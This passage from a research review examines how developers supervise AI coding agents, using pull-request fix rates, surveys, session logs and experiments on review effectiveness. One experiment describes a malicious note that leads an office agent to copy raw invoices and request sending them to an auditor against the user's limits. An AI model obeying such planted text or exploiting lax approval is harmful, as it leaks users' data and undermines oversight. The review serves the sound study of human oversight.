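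Like Anthropic's revert rate, the fix rate includes only faults that somebody notices, so a project whose developers check agents' code more closely may have a higher rate. The search also misses repairs that took longer than 30 days or were made in other files.

Agent pull requests that got less review weren't clearly more likely to need a fix after merging. Across all repositories, merges that later needed a fix had slightly less review time and fewer review comments. But among merges in the same repository that changed a similar number of files, the relation with comments reversed, and those with ten times as many review items had 2.4 times the odds of needing a fix. Reviewers probably comment most on difficult changes, which are also the most likely to break. The number of commits was a stronger predictor, and merges with ten times as many commits had 6.1 times the odds of needing a fix.

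### Who noticed the fault

Takerngsaksiri and colleagues classified 263 verified fixes to merged agent pull requests by who opened the fix. The agent that opened the original pull request also opened 69.6% of the fixes, people opened 27.4%, and other agents or bots opened 3.0%. For merged human pull requests, people opened 89.1% of the fixes. Of the agent-opened fixes whose commits could be attributed, 76.4% contained only agent-written commits. That figure excludes Codex because it doesn't sign its commits.

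The paper concludes that agents "largely finish their own job". This conclusion is about who wrote the repairs. It shows that developers delegate repairs as well as new work, but not that the agents found the faults themselves or that no person was involved.

Suppose the coupon fix goes live and a customer complains that gift cards have stopped working. The developer traces the problem to the new cart code, tells the agent what is wrong, and reads the correction before merging it. The data would show an agent fixing its own mistake, just as they would if an automated test had failed overnight and started the agent without anyone's knowledge. They would not distinguish a good deal of supervision after the merge from none.

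"The same agent" also means only the same product, which a different developer may have launched in a new session with no memory of the original work. Russo found that only 8.3% of the repositories in the smaller AIDev set received pull requests from more than one of the five agents. So in most projects, nearly any fix by one of these agents would count as a fix by the same agent, and the 69.6% mainly shows that people who use an agent for the change also use it for the repair.

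AIDev links some pull requests to the issue reports that prompted them, so researchers could check how many of these fixes began with a person's complaint. Session transcripts would show more because they contain the instruction that started each fix.

### Review that leaves no pull-request record

In *What Will Replace Pull Requests?*, Treude and Baltes (2026) reviewed 50 documents, mostly from vendors, maintainers and practitioners, about how agents are changing the way projects accept code. They describe two ways pull-request data will become misleading.

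Developers can review changes in their conversation with the agent instead of in a pull request. Zed, which makes a code editor, has built Delta, a tool for writing, reviewing and merging changes inside such conversations. By September 16, 2026, 33 people had committed 570 changes to Delta's own repository, which has pull requests switched off. Other teams may review in a conversation and still open a pull request at the end. That pull request will have no comments, so a study that relies on comments will count it as unreviewed.

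This could make review appear to decline when it hasn't. For example, a team that reviews all 100 of its monthly changes might discuss 90 in pull requests and 10 in agent conversations in January, then 70 and 30 in June. Its apparent rate of unreviewed changes would triple, from 10% to 30%. Treude and Baltes apply the same caution to a figure from Faros AI, a developer analytics company that found a 31.3% rise in pull requests merged without any review as organisations adopted AI. They say such a figure could go up even if people reviewed every change, though they don't claim that the rise is false.

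The other problem is that some projects disappear from the data. GitHub now lets maintainers turn off pull requests, and a project that does so drops out of any sample of new ones. Others stay in but refuse outside code, including OpenAI's Codex repository and the web browser project Ladybird, which accepts changes only from its maintainers. The remaining sample will look more careless than open source as a whole if the projects that leave are the ones whose maintainers care most about quality, and more careful if they are the ones that agents had overwhelmed.

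Replacing pull requests is still rare. Among the sources that Treude and Baltes reviewed, only Zed reported doing so in practice. This gap in pull request data therefore can't explain the low review rates in AIDev, whose data end in mid-2025, but it will matter more for studies that cover 2026 and later.

### Public projects and company code

The smaller AIDev set contains under 4% of the pull requests in the full dataset, all from public projects with over 100 stars. Many of the rest probably come from people who work alone and have no colleague to review them. Company code is missing, although more than half of the agent pull requests that GitHub counts are probably in private repositories.

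The figures for companies could be higher or lower than for these projects. Colleagues can discuss a change in person or in chat, which leaves no comment on GitHub. Companies also receive few pull requests from strangers, so they have less to reject. Many require an approval before every merge, which raises the recorded review rate towards 100%, as at Bashi AI, whether or not anyone reads more of the code.

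One project's figures are a poor guide to another's, even among popular public projects. Russo estimates that differences between repositories explain about 40% of the variation in how long agents' pull requests stay open, even after controlling for the agent, the size of the change and the project's popularity. The repositories also differed more in how long agents' pull requests stayed open than in how long people's did. A company that wants to know whether its staff check agents' work would learn more from sampling its own merges and asking the people who approved them what they read than from other projects' figures.

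## Surveys and interviews with developers

Session logs and pull requests record what developers type and click, but don't show when they read along silently, try out a new feature in the browser, or decide not to use an agent. Several groups asked developers about this in 2026. The answers have weaknesses that logs don't, because people forget, want to look careful, and choose whether to take part.

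### How 203 developers say they supervise

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 people who use coding agents. The survey ran for five weeks in August and September, first through social media posts and referrals, mainly on LinkedIn, and then through Prolific, a service that pays people to take part in research. The researchers rejected almost two thirds of the 583 submissions. Most of the rejected submissions (251) came from the social media group and were completed in less than 13 minutes, though the questionnaire was designed to take 20 to 30. Five respondents identified themselves as bots. In the final sample, 64% of people lived in the United States, about half used agents daily, and 79% used Claude Code.

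Of the 203 respondents, 57% said they watch the agent's output and step in when needed. Their most common reasons for stepping in were that the agent had misunderstood the task (65%), chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%), or changed more than they had asked for (51%). Fewer (34%) cited a risky command. Asked when an agent should pause and check in, 65% chose changes to critical, production or security-sensitive code, and 57% chose ambiguous instructions.

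Much of the checking developers described happens outside the agent. To review the agent's code, 63% compared the result with the requirements and 56% inspected the changed lines, while 38% relied on automated tests and 21% on another developer. Although 83% said agents had reduced their workload, 63% rated at least five of ten supervision activities as very or extremely mentally demanding.

The survey also covers work that developers do without an agent. 59% said they do this when it is faster or easier, and 51% when they want to understand a problem deeply or practise a skill. Agent logs contain none of this work, so they can't show what share of a developer's job goes to agents.

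### Autonomy by activity and by developer

Wu and colleagues asked people to rate how much autonomy they give agents in 11 activities, from 1 (close supervision) to 5 (independent work). A pilot version of the question used the five user roles from Feng and colleagues' scale, but participants found them hard to interpret. Ratings of 4 or 5 were most common for testing (53%) and documentation (51%), and least common for planning (34%) and for security and compliance (39%).

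To compare developers with activities, the researchers fitted a model that splits each rating into four parts:

rating = overall average + developer's tendency + activity's tendency + remainder

Differences between developers accounted for 27.6% of the variance in ratings, and differences between activities for 2.1%. The standard deviation between developers was therefore about 3.6 times the standard deviation between activities (√(27.6 ÷ 2.1)).

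Some of that difference may come from how people use rating scales. One developer's 4 may describe the same behaviour as another's 3, and the model counts this as a difference between developers. Workplaces matter too, since someone who writes software for a hospital may supervise everything more closely than someone who builds games. The result therefore doesn't show that autonomy depends mainly on personality.

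The remaining 70.3% of the variance includes measurement error and cases in which a developer trusts the agent with some activities but not others. The activities are also broad. "Testing", for example, covers both a test of a button's colour and a test of the payment system.

In *Hedwig*, Shukla, Feng and Wang (2026) surveyed 21 experienced users of coding agents before building an agent that learns when to ask for approval. They report that the same programmer may want strict control over some files or actions and much lighter control over others, depending on the task, the risk and the stage of the work. Eleven of the 21 preferred check-ins at key milestones, and two wanted them only when something risky or unexpected happened.

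Those counts come from 21 people, so they are only a rough guide, and they describe what people want rather than what they do. Wu and colleagues suggest that the two may differ partly because many agents set permissions for a whole session or project. A developer who wants to approve changes to the payment code but not to the help pages may settle for one setting for both.

### Careful with code, less careful with actions

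An agent can delete data or read a password without leaving a trace in the finished code, so even a careful code review may miss it. Wu and colleagues asked people how often they approve seven kinds of agent action without close review. Of those asked, 64% said they often do so for at least one kind. The share for each kind ranged from 21% for reading secrets and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected tools.

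Among people who carefully review most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one kind of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others. With about 100 people in each group, the sample is too small to rule out a moderate difference, but the answers clearly show that many careful code reviewers are less careful with actions.

People who gave agents more autonomy didn't seem to compensate with other precautions. They tended to approve more actions without close review and weren't significantly more likely to use safeguards such as restricted access. People who knew of security or privacy problems with agents were also more likely to approve actions without close review (70% compared with 43%). Candour may explain part of this difference, since people willing to report problems may also be more willing to admit that they don't review actions closely.

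Approving a familiar, harmless command without close review can be sensible. The survey also had no question about lists of pre-approved commands. Developers who pre-approve routine commands see only the unusual prompts, and may review those closely while letting far more commands through overall. Half of the respondents sometimes approve code they don't fully understand because rewriting it would take too long, which is harder to excuse.

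### Supervision stage by stage

Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026), in *The Work Behind Delegation*, watched 19 experienced developers use agents on their own projects for about 40 minutes each. The developers thought aloud as they worked, then drew diagrams of how they supervise agents. From this, the researchers adapted an older framework by Sheridan, who studied how people supervise automated systems such as autopilots and industrial robots. Their version has seven stages. The last column of the table below adds what each stage would normally leave in a session log.

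| Stage | What the developer does | Trace in the session log |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | Sets the goal, limits and success criteria, often over several drafts | The instruction, but not drafts written elsewhere |
| Monitor | Follows the agent's reasoning, commands and edits | None, unless the developer types something or stops the agent |
| Wait | Leaves the agent running and does something else | None |
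| Review | Reads the changes, runs tests or tries out the feature | Only the requests that follow |
| Teach | Tells the agent what to correct | The follow-up prompt |
| Manual Fix | Corrects the code by hand | None, unless the log also compares files |
| Update Assets | Adds lessons to instruction files or project documents | Sometimes an edit to those files |

A log doesn't show whether a developer is supervising an agent by monitoring it or just waiting. The developers moved between the two. One backend developer would read for a bit, do something else, and stop the agent if something seemed "really off" when they came back. Another sometimes watched YouTube while waiting.

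In Sheridan's framework, people make a plan and then translate it into commands. These developers usually gave the agent the written plan as its first instruction, so a long opening prompt may contain much of the supervision. One developer revised the plan with the AI until satisfied, then handed over the work. If the planning took place in a separate conversation, a classifier would probably label the later session "directive".

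The study is better evidence of what kinds of supervision exist than of how much each developer supervises. People who know a researcher is watching probably monitor more than usual. Park and colleagues also showed participants Sheridan's stages before they drew their diagrams, which may have influenced how they divided their work.

### Handing supervision to other agents

Park and colleagues then used the seven stages to analyse 102 Reddit threads with 12,912 comments, posted between May and August 2026. In them, developers described passing some supervision to other agents. One developer had agents watch for stuck agents and help them recover. Another had an "Advisor" agent criticise an "Implementer" agent's work and send it back until nothing was left to fix.

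The developers delegated review more than any other work. Some had models from several companies check each other's work, because they expected each model to miss different problems. One developer ran separate reviews for security and data loss, gaps in the tests, and overengineering, because a single review of everything tended to give generic advice. Developers also set up hooks, which are small programs that run automatically at a fixed point in the agent's work. One hook ran the most relevant test after each edit, which alerted the agent immediately if the edit had broken something.

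Many developers kept some of the work for themselves. One built a relay that passes messages between Claude and Codex but freezes and sends an alert if anything unusual happens. Another reviewed changes only after agents had caught the obvious mistakes. Developers also made small corrections by hand when explaining them to the agent would take longer. One periodically rewrote a risky piece of code without the agent, "just to keep the map in my head".

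In these arrangements, much of the human supervision happens once, during setup, when the developer decides what the reviewing agents look for, when they stop, and when they call a person. That may work well for faults the developer can foresee, but it is less effective against a mistake in the plan itself. If the developer of the online shop wrongly believes that coupons should apply to gift cards, an agent that checks the code against that plan will approve the code, whichever company made the agent's model.

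The threads don't show how common any of this is, because the researchers selected those with the most passages about supervision. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, only 12% said they rely on another AI tool to review the agent's code. This share may be low even though bots are often the only recorded reviewers on GitHub, because a project can install a bot that comments on every pull request whether or not its developers rely on the comments. For now, it seems safer to assume that only an enthusiastic minority of developers habitually delegate review.

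### What the large surveys ask

Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, runs one of the largest developer surveys. For 2026, Stack Overflow (2026) reports 30,903 responses from 169 countries. One question asked how far people trusted "the output from AI tools or AI agents as part of your workflow", and 14,304 people answered it:

| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| "I trust it when I can easily verify the output" | 48.0% |
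| "I trust it for many tasks, but not important work decisions" | 16.3% |
| "I trust it for low-risk work tasks only" | 16.3% |
| "I do not trust it for most work tasks" | 12.3% |
| "I trust it for many tasks, including important work decisions" | 6.6% |
| "Not sure / I do not use AI tools" | 0.5% |

Stack Overflow adds up the four answers that begin with "I trust it" and reports that 87% have some trust in AI output, "a huge increase from 31% last year". This comparison doesn't show that trust has risen, though it may well have. Tech Brew (2025) reports that 46% distrusted the accuracy of AI tools in 2025. Many of those people could now truthfully choose "when I can easily verify the output", which counts as trust although it describes someone who wants to check. The answer also doesn't show whether they do check.

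Fewer than 7% of developers trust AI with important decisions, which fits with how they use it. Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026) reports that 67% of those who develop with AI use it to write code in areas they know, but only 20% use it to deploy, run or repair live systems. Some of the gap may arise because many developers don't run live systems.

Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026) describes a smaller survey of 1,100 people from late April. Asked "Are you using AI agents in your work (development or otherwise)?", 59% said yes, up from 31% in the 2025 annual survey. Daily use rose from 14% to 37%. Because the question includes "or otherwise", someone who uses an agent only to sort email also counts.

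The doubling is probably roughly right, but the two surveys seem to have reached different kinds of people. The share who use no AI at all also rose, from 14% to 21%, which would be strange in a year of rapid adoption if the samples were alike. In the April survey, 63% said they rarely or never let agents run entirely on autopilot, and 60% blocked agents from making system changes without approval.

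### Which way the answers lean

Recall error can bias the results in either direction. Wu and colleagues asked people to think about the past month or their most recent typical one. Someone who approved hundreds of commands in that time will remember when the agent rewrote the wrong module better than the approvals they clicked through. That would make people overstate how closely they supervise. But they may also forget many short checks and so understate the time they spend supervising. In a 2025 trial that Wu and colleagues cite, experienced open-source developers believed AI had made them faster, but they had taken 19% longer with it.

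Developers who want to appear careful will probably overstate how much they review and understate how often they approve actions carelessly. The survey by Wu and colleagues was anonymous, which reduces this bias, but people may also want to look careful to themselves. The admissions in these surveys are therefore more believable than the claims of good practice, and the true share who often approve some actions without close review may be higher than 64%. But where AI use is mandatory, employees may exaggerate how much they delegate. DORA's *Survey Questions*, from Google's research programme on software teams, includes a question on how far people feel that AI use at work is mandatory.

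Self-selection depends on how a survey recruits its respondents. Stack Overflow promotes its annual survey mainly through its own website, blog and email list, according to Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026). People who now ask an agent instead of visiting the site are less likely to see the survey, which would make delegation look rarer than it is. Stack Overflow's *The 2026 Developer Survey is now open (for human developers only)!* (2026) encouraged people to share the survey wherever they liked, which may have helped it reach some of them.

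Trust in AI also varies with how often people use it. In a survey reported in Stack Overflow's *Domain expertise still wanted* (2026), 47% of weekly users named lack of trust in the results as a barrier to learning with AI, compared with 38% of daily users. A sample with a larger share of daily users would therefore show more trust, even if no one's opinion had changed.

The three smaller studies recruited only current users and so left out people who tried agents and gave up, which makes delegation look more common than it is among all developers. The time limit that Wu and colleagues set probably removed a lot of fraud, but it may also have favoured careful people, since someone who rushes through a questionnaire may rush through permission prompts too.

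Weighting can correct only for traits that a survey measures. JetBrains' *State of Developer Ecosystem Report* (2025), from a company that makes code editors, covers 24,534 developers and weights their answers by location, employment, programming languages and use of JetBrains products. The company still warns that its own users may have been more likely to respond. No survey can adjust for how carefully people read code, because nobody knows how much this varies among developers overall.

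### What people say and what logs record

A few of these answers have a rough counterpart in the logs:

| Behaviour | What developers say | What logs record |
|---|---|---|
| Using one agent at a time | 69% use a single agent (Stack Overflow) | 64–67% of Codex users outside OpenAI had no overlapping turns in a week |
| Leaving the agent alone | 63% rarely or never let agents run on autopilot (Stack Overflow) | 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start in bypass mode |
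| Stepping in | 57% watch and intervene when needed (Wu and colleagues) | People interrupt 5–9% of Claude Code turns |

The survey and log figures for single agents agree well, although they cover different people. One would expect them to agree, since the question is easy to answer and no answer is embarrassing.

The autopilot figures are closer than they look. If 63% of developers never used bypass mode and the other 37% used it in two thirds of their sessions, bypass mode would account for 25% of all sessions (0.37 × 0.67 ≈ 0.25), assuming every developer ran the same number of sessions. People may also mean different things by "autopilot". A developer who skips every permission prompt but watches the screen could truthfully answer "never".

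The figures for stepping in don't conflict either, because "when needed" can describe someone who follows every step and rarely finds a reason to object, or someone who glances at the screen once an hour. In both the survey and Anthropic's logs, the most common reason for stepping in is to correct the agent. But the second most common reason in the logs is that the agent was slow, hanging or doing too much, while the top three reasons in the survey all concern what the agent was trying to do. People may forget the times they were merely impatient, but the difference could also arise because the survey counts people and the logs count interruptions.

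The gap between reported and observed behavior is widest for approvals. In the survey, 36% of respondents named no kind of action that they often approve without close review, yet fewer than 14% of the paid testers in Anthropic's experiment refused a dangerous command. The testers had little to lose, so this doesn't prove that the survey respondents overstated how carefully they check. A fair test would compare developers' answers about checking with their own sessions. Anthropic has already linked survey answers to sessions for its Economic Index, so it could do this by adding a few questions about checking.

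## Inferring human involvement from usage figures

Linking survey answers to sessions would show whether developers check as much as they think they do, but not whether human involvement is shrinking. Most published figures are rates, such as interruptions per turn or comments per pull request, and a rate can fall even as people spend more hours supervising.

### Attention per task and in total

Total attention follows from a simple identity:

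total attention = number of tasks × attention per task

If developers complete six times as many tasks and give each one half as much attention, their total attention triples (6 × ½ = 3). The table shows this calculation for a hypothetical developer whose tasks also get bigger.

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks per day | 5 | 30 | × 6 |
| Agent actions per task | 20 | 40 | × 2 |
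| Changed lines per task | 50 | 100 | × 2 |
| Attention per task | 20 minutes | 10 minutes | × ½ |
| Attention per action | 60 seconds | 15 seconds | × ¼ |
| Attention per changed line | 24 seconds | 6 seconds | × ¼ |
| Attention per working day | 100 minutes | 300 minutes | × 3 |

The relevant row depends on the question. Attention per line or per action matters most for whether faults are getting through, and attention per day matters more for whether developers are becoming bystanders. A developer's time each day is also limited. If this developer's tasks doubled again, spending ten minutes on each would take ten hours, so the developer would have to spend even less time on each or get help.

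*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) gives real figures for most of the terms in the identity. The study covers 802 developers at a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer told staff in June 2025 to use AI to double merged pull requests per engineer. By April 2026 the company had roughly done so. Total pull requests had grown to 3.1 times their early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers had grown to only 1.5 times.

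People reviewed more pull requests even as the share they reviewed fell, because total volume rose 3.1 times. The share with any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. The number with some human review still rose about 2.4 times (3.1 × 68 ÷ 89), and the number with a written comment rose about 1.7 times (3.1 × 21 ÷ 39). The number of reviewers rose about 1.5 times, so the number of pull requests with a written comment was nearly flat per reviewer (1.7 ÷ 1.5 ≈ 1.1). This fits He and colleagues' finding that the median reviewer kept writing about three commented reviews a month while approvals without a comment roughly doubled.

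Reviewers seem to have done about as much visible reviewing as before, spread over twice as many changes. The median change also grew, from 35 lines to 61. If the median reflects how much changes grew overall, commented reviews per changed line fell to a bit under a third of their earlier rate.

Comparing AI-written code with other code would not have shown this decline, because pull requests that the company labelled as AI-written were no less likely to get a human review than others by the same author in the same month. The company had set a public target and put no limit on AI spending, so its reviewers were probably under more pressure than those at most employers.

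Both parts of the identity can also rise together. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (2026) studied projects that adopted GitHub's Copilot as a reviewer. After adoption, maintainers reviewed about 14% more comments per pull request and 10% more pull requests, or roughly a quarter more comments in all (1.14 × 1.10 ≈ 1.25), so the tool apparently increased the review work it was meant to reduce.

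Weekly figures per person are rare. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users now spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool. That average may suggest that users stay involved, but it doesn't measure how much attention they pay, since an agent can work in one window while its user reads email in another.

### When the mix of users changes

Anthropic found that new users ran about 20% of their sessions on full auto-approve, and the most experienced users ran over 40%. The table below rounds these figures to 20% and 40% and varies the proportions of the two groups.

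| | Experienced users' share of sessions | Auto-approve, experienced | Auto-approve, new | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 40% | 20% | 26% |
| B | 10% | 40% | 20% | 22% |
| C | 10% | 44% | 22% | 24.2% |

When many newcomers join, the product goes from A to B. The average falls by four points, from 26 (0.3 × 40 + 0.7 × 20) to 22 (0.1 × 40 + 0.9 × 20), and a reader might conclude that people had become more cautious, although nobody changed a setting. If newcomers try the agent and give up, the product goes from B to A, and auto-approval seems to spread. Going from A to C is more misleading, because the average drops even though both groups delegate a tenth more than before.

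A change in the mix of users can move the average only by a limited amount. That amount is the change in one group's share times the gap between the groups, which here is 20% of 20 points, or four points. Even if every user were a newcomer, the average would be 20%. If it fell to 15%, either some users must have changed their behaviour or there must be further differences within the groups.

Average review counts depend on the mix of agents as much as on the mix of people. According to *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026), pull requests from GitHub's Copilot agent get 3.6 human reviews on average, while those from Devin and Codex typically get one or two. If the other agents in a sample averaged 1.5 reviews, increasing Copilot's share from 20% to 40% would raise the overall average from 1.9 to 2.3, even if no reviewer changed their behavior.

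*Habituation at the Gate* followed 400 reviewers of agents' pull requests and compared the first and second halves of their work. Approvals rose from 30.1% of reviews to 36.8%, with 52% of reviewers becoming more approving and 28% becoming less so. Because the study followed the same people, the rise can't be the result of lenient reviewers joining. It could still reflect changes in the pull requests. They didn't get smaller, but agents improved during 2025, and better code deserves more approvals.

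The paper also reports a larger rise, of 14.5 points, between the first and last tenths of reviews when ordered by experience. That figure may be less reliable, because if the paper ranked reviews by a simple running count, the last tenth would come almost entirely from the busiest reviewers, which would reintroduce the composition effect.

### When the product or the classifier changes

Usage figures also change when companies change their products. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026), auto mode became available to all users on July 10, five weeks before Anthropic began making it the default. Approvals per session must have dropped in steps around those dates, regardless of what developers were paying attention to.

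The rollout created a useful comparison group. Enterprise customers kept the old default in August, and users who had pinned a setting kept theirs. Anthropic could use interruptions, corrections and reverts among these users as a baseline for the people whose default changed.

Smaller product changes can also affect usage figures. A sandbox is a closed-off environment that limits what an agent can damage, so the product can let more commands run without asking. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's report that sandboxing cut permission prompts in Claude Code by 84%. A developer who used to see 100 prompts and refuse four would then see 16. If the sandbox removed only prompts for harmless commands, the developer would still refuse four, and the refusal rate would rise from 4% to 25% without the developer being any more careful.

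Approval counts are also hard to interpret because one click can cover a single command or many. According to *Let the Agent Do It?*, Codex and GitHub's command-line agent let people approve an action once or for a whole session. Some products ask people to approve a plan instead of each step. Anthropic says 62% of Claude Code users have either used bypass mode or told the software not to ask again about shell commands.

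Faster models shorten turns, so a smaller share of turns gets interrupted even if people step in just as often per hour.

Using helper agents can move the measures of autonomy in opposite directions. If four of them finish in ten minutes a job that takes one agent 40, the turn is a quarter as long, which looks like less autonomy, but four times as many agents are running at once, which looks like more, even though the developer typed the same instruction.

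Replacing a classifier can have a similar effect. If exactly half of the conversations in a sample are complete handovers, a model that recognises 90% of the handovers and mislabels 10% of the rest will label 50% of the sample as handovers. A newer model that recognises 95% and mislabels 15% will label 55%. Companies that publish a series of figures should label an old sample with both models every time they switch and compare the results, as Appel and colleagues did when they found a four-point difference in Anthropic's automation figures.

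### Whether people who supervise catch mistakes

Even perfect data on how much attention developers pay to agents' changes wouldn't show how effective that attention is. A team that reads every change and notices 40% of the faults catches no more faults than a team that reads half the changes and notices 80% of the faults in them. Only a few experiments have studied how effective review is, and most are from 2026.

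The most relevant study is *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), in which 36 people wrote small Python functions with a coding agent. Each person did six tasks. In two, the agent's code was correct, in two it visibly failed the supplied checks, and in two it passed the checks but broke one of the written requirements. In a billing task, for example, the code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. The researchers had told participants that passing the checks didn't guarantee correct code.

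They could follow 71 attempts at the tasks with hidden faults:

| How far the person got | Attempts |
|---|---|
| Did some checking beyond the compulsory checks | 65 |
| Checked something relevant to the requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the fault | 35 |
| Recognised the fault | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Two more people fixed the fault in other ways, bringing the total to 28 of 71 (39%). A log of activity would have shown extra checking in 92% of attempts, but much of it was rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own work. In 34 of the 43 failed attempts with a confidence rating, the person rated their confidence that the code met all requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5.

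Typing was a poor sign of supervision. People who fixed the fault spent 62% of the task without typing, compared with 43% for those who missed it. They may have been reading or thinking about what could go wrong. Telemetry that counts only keystrokes as activity, as Jellyfish's supervision score seems to, would tend to rank these two groups in the wrong order. Successful attempts also took almost twice as long (10.8 minutes against 5.8), though some of that time must have gone into the repair.

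Experience with agents made no measurable difference to how many faults people fixed, but skill in Python did. Beginners fixed 17% and advanced programmers 57%, though those groups had only six and seven people. If this holds more widely, how many Claude Code sessions someone has had is a weak guide to how well they supervise it.

After three tasks, participants saw how well their code had worked. In the second round they were no more likely to do extra checks, but their checks were better targeted, and they fixed 51% of the hidden faults, up from 28%. The tasks were short, and one participant admitted to making less effort because nothing was at stake. The success rate also ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another, so the 39% depends heavily on which faults the researchers planted.

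*Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman, Murali and colleagues, 2026) reports a narrower experiment, in which 86 Python programmers judged whether AI-written assertions were correct. An assertion is a line of code that states what must be true of a result, and agents write them as part of their tests. The programmers accepted 74% of the correct assertions and 51% of the incorrect ones, so they distinguished between the two only weakly, and they were about equally confident in judging both kinds. Misleading or incomplete explanations made them more confident than no explanation. The assertions came from older models, and newer models may make fewer mistakes, or mistakes that are harder to see.

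Approving actions works even worse, at least in Anthropic's experiment, where paid testers refused 13.6% of dangerous commands. Willison (2026), a developer who blogs about AI tools, accepts that people stop reading approval prompts that appear every few steps, but wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's security claims for auto mode.

People can do better when the approval prompt shows them more. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) asked 80 volunteers to approve or deny requests from an office agent. In one scenario, the user has allowed the agent to send an auditor only summary totals. A malicious note leads the agent to copy the raw invoices into a file, and it then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient and file name look fine, and only the earlier steps show what is wrong.

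Participants approved 55% of the unsafe requests when they saw an ordinary prompt, 32.5% when they saw the user's original instruction and a full log of earlier steps, and 24.2% when they saw the same facts arranged around the consequence of the action. The difference between the last two rates could be due to chance. Participants also took longer when they had better information, with a median of 33 to 39 seconds per decision instead of 16. An approval in one product may represent much more checking than an approval in another. Half of the requests were unsafe, so these volunteers had far more reason to stay alert than a developer who sees one bad command in a thousand.

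More time doesn't guarantee a better check, however. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026), Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues tracked the eyes of 32 software practitioners as they reviewed code. People had written all of it, but some passages were labelled as AI-written. Participants looked at the labelled passages for longer, by up to 60% in more complex code, but didn't scan them in finer detail. The code contained planted faults, but the researchers chose not to measure who found them. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) studied agents that operate a computer. A new display helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but didn't meaningfully improve their accuracy.

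In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), people supervising a web-browsing agent were less likely to fall for manipulative page designs in 14 of 16 tasks, but they paid less attention to the rest of the page.

This is thin evidence for a claim about professional developers. Only Dissanayake and colleagues measured whether people supervising a coding agent found faults in its work, and their participants were mostly intermediate programmers with an average age of 25. None of the experiments tested experienced developers on projects they knew and would have to maintain. Those developers might catch far more faults, or they might trust a familiar agent too much. Still, the experiments show that an approval, a review or an open window does not prove that someone would have caught a mistake.

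### Shrinking or moving

Usage figures have two main interpretations. One is that human involvement is shrinking, so people spend less effort on supervision altogether. The other is that it is moving, away from single actions and towards planning beforehand and review afterwards. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) supports the second as a description of what some developers do, since it found them exercising oversight from configuration and planning through to ongoing verification. The two interpretations lead to different predictions, but not for every figure:

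| Figure | If involvement is shrinking | If it is moving to planning and review |
|---|---|---|
| Approvals of single actions | Fall | Fall |
| Interruptions per hour of agent work | Fall | Fall or stay level |
| People's share of planning decisions | Falls | Stays level or rises |
| Rejected or revised plans | Fall | Stay level or rise |
| Human review time per changed line | Falls | Stays level or rises |
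| Faults people catch before merging | Fall | Stay level or rise |

Approvals are easy to count, but they can't distinguish developers who supervise less from those who have shifted their effort to the plan and the finished code. Interruptions are only slightly better evidence, because developers who focus on the plan and the finished code have less reason to watch the agent in between and may rarely interrupt it. Anthropic found that experienced users interrupt more often, which is consistent with a third possibility, that people stop approving actions and start watching the agent instead.

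Planning decisions would be a much better test, but the published split is a single average over seven months. To detect a change, a researcher would have to measure the same developers twice, a year apart, with the same classifier. They would also have to separate the plans people wrote from the ones they approved with little scrutiny.

For review, the answer depends on whether one measures each change or the total. At the company that He and colleagues studied, human review became shallower per change, as expected under the first interpretation, while the total number of commented reviews rose, as expected under the second. Much of the checking also moved to software. The share of pull requests with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%, so a count that combined AI and human reviews would have shown review increasing. Reverts became more numerous but did not rise as a share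 of all pull requests, which is somewhat reassuring, though reverts only reflect faults that someone noticed.

Predictions about review should be in hours, not shares of the working day, since review's share can rise simply because writing code takes less time. *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (2026) surveyed developers twice, and they described moving from doing the work to supervising it. The figures showed a shift in balance from creating code towards verifying it, but no increase in reviewing itself.

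Supervision may also be less effective when it happens earlier. Yan (2026) tested this in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* with 113 people who had no professional software background. They supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Some participants approved each action individually, while others first wrote standing rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. The rules cut the number of prompts from 18 to about 11, but total time, including the time spent writing rules, was not reliably lower. The rule-writers also blocked 20 percentage points less of the unwanted behaviour. However, they had set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", which postponed most decisions until the agent acted, and they then approved many of the actions they could have ruled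 out in advance.
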